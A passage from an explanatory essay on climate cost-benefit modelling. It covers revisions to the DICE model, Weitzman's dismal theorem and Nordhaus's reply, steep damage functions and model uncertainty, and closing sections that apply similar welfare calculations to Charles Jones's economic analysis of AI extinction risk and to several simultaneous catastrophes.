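Barrage and Nordhaus made several of the same corrections as Hänsel and colleagues. They adopted the FAIR carbon cycle, raised damages and let climate policy control other greenhouse gases, which increased the emissions that policy can reach to 140% of industrial carbon dioxide emissions in 2020. Unlike Hänsel and colleagues, they included the cost of controlling these gases.

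There seems to be no published breakdown of the fall in optimal warming from 3.5 °C to 2.6 °C. In the working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus left a review of the changes since DICE-2016 for future work. Their results allow a rough estimate:

- **Climate equations and other gases: about 0.5 °C.** Under current policy, the working paper projects slightly more carbon dioxide in 2100 than DICE-2016 did (884 parts per million instead of 854), but warming of 4.0 °C instead of 4.5 °C.
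- **Damages: perhaps 0.3 °C.** Tripling the damages in DICE-2023 lowers the optimum by 0.8 °C, and the actual increase was about one half.
- **Discounting: about 0.1 °C.** The average rate fell from 4.2% to 3.9% in the working paper, and the published version changed it again.

These already add up to the whole 0.9 °C, without counting the extra cuts in other gases that policy can now make. The effects must therefore overlap, or other revisions must have raised the optimum.

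The run with tripled damages assumes a loss of 9% at 3 °C, which Barrage and Nordhaus call a reasonable middle ground among Howard and Sterner's preferred estimates. They had reservations about the sample and methods behind those estimates, but accepted the result as a reasonable, more pessimistic reading of the evidence. In the working paper, optimal warming in this run is 1.93 °C in 2100 and falls to 1.66 °C by 2150. Nordhaus's model therefore supports a 2 °C limit if damages are about three times his central estimate, with the discount rate unchanged.

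### Damage to growth and to health

In the standard formula, a hot year reduces output in that year but leaves most of the economy's capacity to grow intact. Some economists think heat slows growth itself, which would do far more harm because the losses accumulate. If growth falls from 2% to 1.9% a year, output after 80 years is about 7.5% lower than it would have been.

Glanemann, Willner and Levermann (2020), in *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, included such losses in DICE-2013. They adjusted the damage function until the model reproduced estimates by Marshall Burke and colleagues of how growth had varied with temperature in the past. The optimal warming was about 2 °C. When they repeated the analysis with 1,000 resampled versions of the estimates, the median optimum was 2.1 °C, with a likely range of 1.8 °C to 3.0 °C.

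The optimal temperature fell less than the damages rose because the cost of cutting emissions increases steeply for targets near today's temperature. Once the optimum is close to that level, even much higher damages hardly lower it further. But the method assumes that the effects of past temperature changes will hold in a much warmer world, and Glanemann and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation or tipping points could invalidate this assumption.

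In DICE-2016, deaths make up less than 5% of the damage. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) added a separate estimate of temperature-related deaths and left the rest of the model unchanged. This lowered optimal warming in 2100 from 3.5 °C to 2.4 °C, with full decarbonisation by 2050. The optimal path leads to 9 million extra deaths by 2100, compared with 83 million in the model's baseline.

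These results depend on the value of a lost year of life, which Bressler sets at four times annual consumption per person. They also depend on uncertain projections of deaths. In the low estimate, an extra ton of carbon dioxide prevents more deaths than it causes. Bressler warns against treating 2.4 °C as a definitive optimum, because the model still has the other flaws of DICE-2016, including its climate equations.

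### The cost of cutting emissions

Critics have paid less attention to abatement costs, but these can change the optimal policy just as much. They depend on the backstop price, which Barrage and Nordhaus set at $515 a ton in 2050, the median from a set of detailed energy models. Barrage and Nordhaus admit that this is high compared with some estimates for renewables or carbon capture.

Adding up the cost of every ton from the first to the last gives the share of output needed to eliminate emissions:

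θ = backstop price × emissions per dollar of output / 2.6

In 2020, the backstop costs about $695 a ton, and the world emits about 0.41 kg per dollar of output, counting the other gases. The formula then gives the model's 11%. The share falls to 2.7% by 2100, mostly because the economy emits less per dollar. The backstop's price falls only about 30% over that period, and by 0.1% a year after 2050.

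If the backstop cost half as much, the optimal carbon price for 2050 would avoid about 60% of emissions instead of 39%, and so exceed the 55% avoided on the 2 °C path. If it cost twice as much, the same price would avoid only about 25%, slightly less than the extended Paris pledges. These figures exclude the backstop cost's effect on the optimal carbon price, but they show that plausible changes in that cost can move emissions cuts across the whole range of policies under debate.

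DICE may overstate the cost of cutting emissions because it takes technical progress as given. Building more solar panels makes the next ones cheaper, so early cuts have a benefit that the model omits. Barrage and Nordhaus say there is overwhelming evidence that innovation responds to prices and regulations, but they found the link hard to model. When Glanemann and colleagues replaced the cost function with ones based on three scenarios from a detailed energy model, the median optimum was 1.8 °C, 1.9 °C or 2.0 °C, depending on the scenario.

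Assuming a uniform world carbon price probably understates the cost of cutting emissions. So does assuming that farmers can cut methane from cattle at the same rate as power companies cut carbon dioxide. Hänsel and colleagues add that very fast cuts could cause unemployment in some regions, which the cost function does not include.

### Where the estimates stand

Several newer studies support higher damages than Nordhaus used. Wijst, Bosello and colleagues (2023), in *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature*, ran several models with new damage estimates and found that optimal warming was below 2 °C under central assumptions. The benefits of climate policy were 1.5 to 3.9 times the costs, without counting biodiversity, health or tipping points.

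In December 2025, however, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz retracted one of the most prominent high estimates. Their paper, *The economic commitment of climate change* (2024), had projected that warming would reduce world income by 19% by mid-century. Critics found that faulty data for Uzbekistan had a large effect on the results. Without that country, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Kotz and colleagues' corrected estimate for mid-century was 17%, with a wider margin of error.

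The case for lower damages rests mainly on doubts that heat has a lasting effect on growth. *The GDP-temperature relationship* (Newell, Prest and Sexton, 2021) compared 800 statistical models and found little statistical basis for choosing among them. Among the best-performing models, those with lasting growth effects were consistent with anything from an 84% loss of output by 2100 to a 359% gain. Those in which heat affects only the level of output gave losses of around 1% to 3%, close to those in DICE. These estimates cover only economic output, so they don't show that deaths or damage to nature are small.

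The disagreement hadn't narrowed much by 2026. Rennels and colleagues, in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, combined published components into 100 models and calculated the best policy for each. About 80% of these policies reached zero emissions after 2050, and 30% after 2100. Damages and projections of economic and population growth mattered most. The costliest mistakes came from weak policy in models where warming slows economic growth.

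Rennels and colleagues then tested each policy in all 100 models. Emitting about 500 billion tons of carbon too much cost four times as much on average as emitting the same amount too little. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss eliminated emissions by 2050 and kept peak warming to 2.2 °C on average. The policy that maximised average welfare, with every model weighted equally, reached zero emissions almost thirty years later.

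## Catastrophic risk and the use of DICE as a template

Each run of DICE follows a single future in which every input has a known value. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* points out that the model therefore ignores risk in both the economy and the climate. Disasters enter only through the damage function, which represents a small chance of ruin as a modest but certain loss. For example, Barrage and Nordhaus account for tipping points by adding a loss of 1% of output at 3 °C of warming.

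For people who dislike risk, the two aren't equivalent. Suppose a society has a 1-in-99 chance of losing 99% of its consumption and otherwise loses nothing, so that its average loss is 1%. With η = 2, the utility of consumption c is −1/c. If normal consumption is 1, expected utility is

98/99 × (−1) + 1/99 × (−1/0.01) = −2

Consuming 0.5 with certainty also gives −2, so the gamble is as bad as a sure loss of half of all consumption. The next table shows the same calculation for a milder disaster and for the values of η in two versions of DICE.

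| Gamble with an average loss of 1% | Equally bad certain loss, η = 0.95 (DICE-2023) | η = 1.45 (DICE-2016) | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of losing 50% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1-in-99 chance of losing 99% | 4.1% | 14% | 50% |

Averaging is a tolerable shortcut for disasters that halve consumption, but it fails badly for those that destroy nearly everything.

Some economists have put risk into DICE directly. In DSICE, a version by Yongyang Cai and colleagues, the climate may pass a tipping point in any year, and the chance rises with temperature. Five tipping points that can trigger one another raise the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. Much of that increase depends on the interaction. Nordhaus found in 2019 that the Greenland ice sheet alone added little to the cost, and tipping points that don't affect each other also add little in DSICE.

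### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, thought the worst outcomes could dominate the calculation. He called the central result of his 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the "dismal theorem".

The argument begins with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

S = 1.2 / (1 − g)

Here 1.2 °C is the warming without feedbacks, and g measures how strongly feedbacks amplify it. As g approaches 1, S rises steeply, so a small error in g can cause a very large error in S. From 22 studies, Weitzman inferred a chance of about 5% that S exceeds 7 °C and about 1% that it exceeds 10 °C. He then added 0.067 to g for carbon escaping from warming soils, which raises 7 °C to 11.5 °C and 10 °C to 22.6 °C. After rounding, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10 °C of warming within about two centuries,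 and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C. He admitted that these were "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

Limited data raises the probability that people should assign to extreme outcomes. Under a normal curve with a known spread, an outcome six standard deviations above the mean has a chance of about one in a billion. If people have to estimate the spread from about ten observations, the right curve is a Student-t distribution, and the chance is about one in 15,000. This distribution has a *fat tail*: the probability of extreme outcomes falls as a power of their size, more slowly than exponentially. More data thins the tail but never makes it fall exponentially, because extreme events are too rare for people to estimate their frequency from the data.

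The last ingredient is utility. Weitzman assumed that each extra degree removes the same percentage of remaining consumption, so the logarithm of consumption, y, falls in a straight line as temperature rises. An extra unit of consumption is worth e^(−ηy), and its expected value is

∫ e^(−ηy) × f(y) dy

where f(y) is the probability density. Towards the bad end, f(y) shrinks like a power of y while e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. The exponential always wins, so the integral is infinite. Society should then give up any amount of consumption today for one more guaranteed unit in the future. If η is above 1, the expected loss of welfare is infinite too.

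The earlier gamble shows how this can happen. With η = 2, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 99.9% of consumption is again as bad as losing half of it for sure, and so is a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 99.99%. If the tail contains all these possibilities, there is no point beyond which an analyst can safely ignore the rest.

Weitzman didn't think society should spend everything it has on climate policy. He made the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and tied it to the value people place on survival:

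minimum consumption = [1 + (η − 1) × λ]^(−1/(η − 1))

λ is the value of a life, in years of consumption. With η = 2 and λ = 100, a rough figure for one person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption. For the survival of civilisation, λ should presumably be much higher, and at 1,000 the minimum falls to 0.1%. The theorem is that the value of a guaranteed future unit grows without limit as λ does. In practice, the analysis has to cover losses of 99% or more, and its result depends on a value of λ that nobody knows.

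### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus accepted that tail events can matter, but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed this argument in a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*.

One condition is that utility falls without bound as consumption nears zero. Nordhaus imagined an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. With such a utility function, deflecting it would be worth the money even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^20. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much. If the value of an extra unit of consumption has a ceiling, its expected value is finite even with a fat tail. A thin-tailed distribution can then sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

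The theorem also requires the tail to be fat enough. Nordhaus measured declines in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The largest was 89%, in Liberia during its civil wars. The chance of a decline fell roughly as a power of its size, with an exponent of about 4.2 for all disasters and 2.4 for those above 70%. Taking the exponent as roughly 3, he concluded that the theorem would need an η of at least 4. This is the threshold for an infinite expected loss; the threshold for an infinite expected value of an extra unit of consumption is 3. Both are well above the values of η in recent versions of DICE. But these countries could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, so their history is weak evidence about a collapse that affects every country at once.

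Nordhaus also took ice cores covering 400,000 years as evidence that climate sensitivity can't be much above 12 °C. He added that Weitzman had exaggerated the probability of very high values by averaging the upper limits of separate studies instead of combining their evidence. Based on later research, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its likely range from 2 °C to 4.5 °C in 2007 to 2.5 °C to 4.0 °C in 2021.

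His broadest objection was that the theorem leaves out policy. If no policy can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, then those impacts, however terrible, shouldn't affect the choice between policies. If several threats each carry an infinite expected loss, the theorem gives no way to rank them, and he wrote that anyone who took it literally would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety".

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that his argument did not depend on the infinity. An analyst can remove it by capping the temperature, the damage or the loss of utility, but the result then depends on where the cap is set. Even with a firm limit on temperature, the harm from 10 °C of warming would remain uncertain. He also listed about half a dozen other serious threats, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems", and suggested that each might deserve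 its own rough estimate. He argued that these threats did not justify ignoring the tail risk of climate change.

Weitzman also doubted that the world could wait for bad news and then change course. About 35% of the carbon dioxide emitted today will still be in the air after 100 years, and about 20% after 1,000 years. He argued that if a policymaker gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed analysis, policy should lean towards the fat-tailed one, just as a homeowner with conflicting advice about fire insurance should lean towards buying it. He conceded that this argument doesn't determine how much to spend.

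Nordhaus was right that the infinite result depends on special assumptions. But Weitzman's weaker claim holds, because removing the infinity still leaves an arbitrary choice about the worst case. In the published version of his reply, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

### When damages rise steeply

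A fat tail of temperatures has little effect on the optimum if the damage function stays nearly flat at high temperatures. Under the quadratic formula in the 2010 version of DICE, it takes about 18 °C of warming to halve world output. Weitzman later proposed an extra term that makes damages rise much faster:

damage = 1 − 1 / (1 + 0.00284 × T² + 0.00000507 × T^6.754)

He chose the last term so that 6 °C of warming destroys half of output. Dietz and Stern (2015), in *Endogenous growth, convexity of damage and climate risk*, also tried a "high" version that reaches 50% at 4 °C. The formulas give these losses:

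| Warming | DICE, 2010 version | Weitzman | Dietz and Stern, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.5% | 3.3% | 14% |
| 4 °C | 4.3% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 6 °C | 9.3% | 50% | 94% |

The DICE and Weitzman damage curves are almost identical at 2 °C, so evidence about mild warming can hardly distinguish between them. There is no direct evidence about how 4 °C or 6 °C of warming would affect a modern economy.

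Simon Dietz and Nicholas Stern, whose review had started the dispute over discounting, kept Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5% and an η of 1.5. They extended the model so that warming could slow growth by damaging capital or productivity, damages could rise steeply, and climate sensitivity was uncertain, with a 5% chance of exceeding 5.3 °C. Average warming on the optimal path peaked at about 3.5 °C in the standard model and at about 2 °C or less in most of the extended runs.

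When warming reduced productivity growth, the peak was about 2 °C even with the quadratic formula, so steep damages alone don't explain this fall. But the shape of the damage function determined whether uncertainty about the climate made policy stricter. The table below shows the share of emissions that the optimal policy avoids in 2055 when warming damages capital. In standard DICE, the share is 27%.

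| Damage function | Climate sensitivity fixed at 3 °C | Climate sensitivity uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 50% | 47% |
| Weitzman | 57% | 63% |
| High | 81% | 99% |

With quadratic damages, uncertainty about climate sensitivity slightly weakens the optimal policy, because more than half of the possible sensitivities are below 3 °C and the hot outcomes do too little harm to offset them. The policy becomes stronger if damages rise steeply, because the hot outcomes then do much more harm. Dietz and Stern advise caution about the largest early emissions cuts, however, because the model doesn't limit how fast emissions can fall.

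They still had to assign a probability to each climate sensitivity. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels and colleagues avoided assigning probabilities to their 100 competing models by using *regret*, the gap between how a policy performs in a model and how the best policy for that model performs. The policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models kept peak warming between 1.8 °C and 2.6 °C, while peak warming across all the candidate policies reached as high as 5 °C.

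The policy with the smallest average regret reached zero emissions in 2050, as did the policy chosen by considering only the worst case. The two differed mainly in how soon they began removing carbon afterwards. The result depends more on which models are in the set, particularly those where warming slows growth, than on whether the rule considers only the worst case.

### False precision

Citing this sensitivity to assumptions, the MIT economist Robert Pindyck called integrated assessment models "close to useless" for policy analysis in *Climate Change Policy* (2013). He argued that modellers can choose discount rates that suit them and that their damage functions have almost no basis in theory or data. He considered catastrophic outcomes the main reason for a strict climate policy, and he argued that nothing can be learned about them from the models. He thought the equations created an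 illusion of knowledge, and he preferred a rough, openly subjective judgement of how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be.

Weitzman, too, objected to the "impression of precision" that standard models give, though he didn't want to abandon them. He recommended running many versions with different assumptions about extremes, trusting the conclusions that hold across them, and telling policymakers when none do.

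The main defence of DICE is that it makes its assumptions explicit. Someone who recommends a carbon price without a model still has to weigh future harm against present cost, but critics can't see how they did it. Dietz and Stern could show which assumptions supported Nordhaus's modest early policies because his equations and code were public. Pindyck's criticism still applies to anyone who presents 2.6 °C as a measurement, since the assumed losses at 4 °C in the table above range from 4.3% to 50%.

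### From warming to extinction

The same kind of calculation can apply to other dangers if an analyst can specify the benefits of the risky activity, the cost of prevention, the link between the activity and the harm, a discount rate and a value for survival. DICE has the first four but no explicit value for survival, because the modellers fix the population in advance and deaths appear only as lost output.

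The DICE utility formula can't be used to evaluate extinction. When η is above 1, c^(1−η)/(1−η) is always negative, so an empty world, with a score of zero, would rank above any inhabited one. This flaw is harmless in DICE, where adding a constant to utility changes no decision. But a model of extinction needs that constant, because it determines how much being alive is worth.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, includes it in his work on artificial intelligence. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop, given that AI could raise growth but might also cause human extinction. The simplest version of his model, which Markus Academy (2023) summarised after a talk he gave, multiplies the probability of survival by the utility of consumption. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction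 each year. After n years of use, expected welfare per person is

e^(−0.01n) × U(c), with c = e^(0.1n) and U(c) = b + c^(1−η)/(1−η)

Jones chose the constant b, which sets the value of life, so that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption today. One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing everything. Society should therefore stop using AI when a year of life is worth 10% divided by 1%, or ten times a year's consumption. The value of life rises as people get richer, and η determines how fast.

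| η | Best number of years of AI use | Final consumption, relative to today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

In Jones's model, a society with η = 1 accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth. With η = 2, extra wealth soon adds so little welfare that even infinite consumption would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14%. A higher η weakens climate policy in DICE, but it makes society more cautious in Jones's model because the people taking the risk are also the ones who would get richer.

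The hazard rate matters just as much. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should stop once a life-year is worth five times annual consumption. It is already worth six times, so society should never start, whatever the value of η. Nobody can estimate the hazard from past extinctions, so it is even less certain than the damage function in DICE. Longer lives could also change the answer. If AI doubled life expectancy but left incomes unchanged, the same reasoning without discounting would justify an extinction risk of up to 50%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

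A second paper by Jones, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), addresses the cost of prevention rather than the use of the technology. American agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head. Over ten years, that is $10,000 a year, or about 12% of output. Removing only a tenth of the risk would be worth a little over 1% of output a year. Jones's fuller model allows for uncertainty about both the risk and how well prevention works, and typically supports spending at least 1% of output a year, even if future generations are given no weight. The discount rate matters much less here than in DICE because the danger is near and threatens people who are already alive.

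Jones's analysis resembles DICE in weighing costs and benefits by their effect on welfare, but its treatment of survival comes from the economics of health. Weitzman noted that his own utility function, with its minimum level of consumption, was essentially the same as one that Robert Hall and Jones used in 2007 to study health spending.

### Several catastrophes at once

Weitzman suggested a separate estimate for each threat, but preventing all of the catastrophes may not be worth the cost even if preventing each one on its own is. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck analysed this problem in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015).

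Let w be the share of consumption that society would give up forever to remove one threat, and p the share that removing it actually costs. With η = 2, the best set of threats to remove is the one that maximises

(1 + the sum of w/(1 − w)) × the product of (1 − p)

Suppose there are three threats, each with w = 20% and p = 15%. Every one of them passes a separate cost-benefit test.

| Threats removed | Most that society would pay | Actual cost | Score |
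|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.000 |
| One | 20% | 15% | 1.063 |
| Two | 33% | 28% | 1.084 |
| Three | 43% | 39% | 1.075 |

The best choice is to remove two threats and leave the third. Paying to remove the first two leaves people poorer today, so giving up another 15% hurts more. Removing them also makes the future safer and richer, so protecting it further is worth less. This problem doesn't arise with ordinary projects because they are too small to change how rich the world is.

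DICE treats climate change as the only threat, so its optimal temperature omits two effects of other dangers. Dangers that society leaves in place make the future poorer on average, which would raise the value of preventing warming. Spending money to remove them would lower that value.
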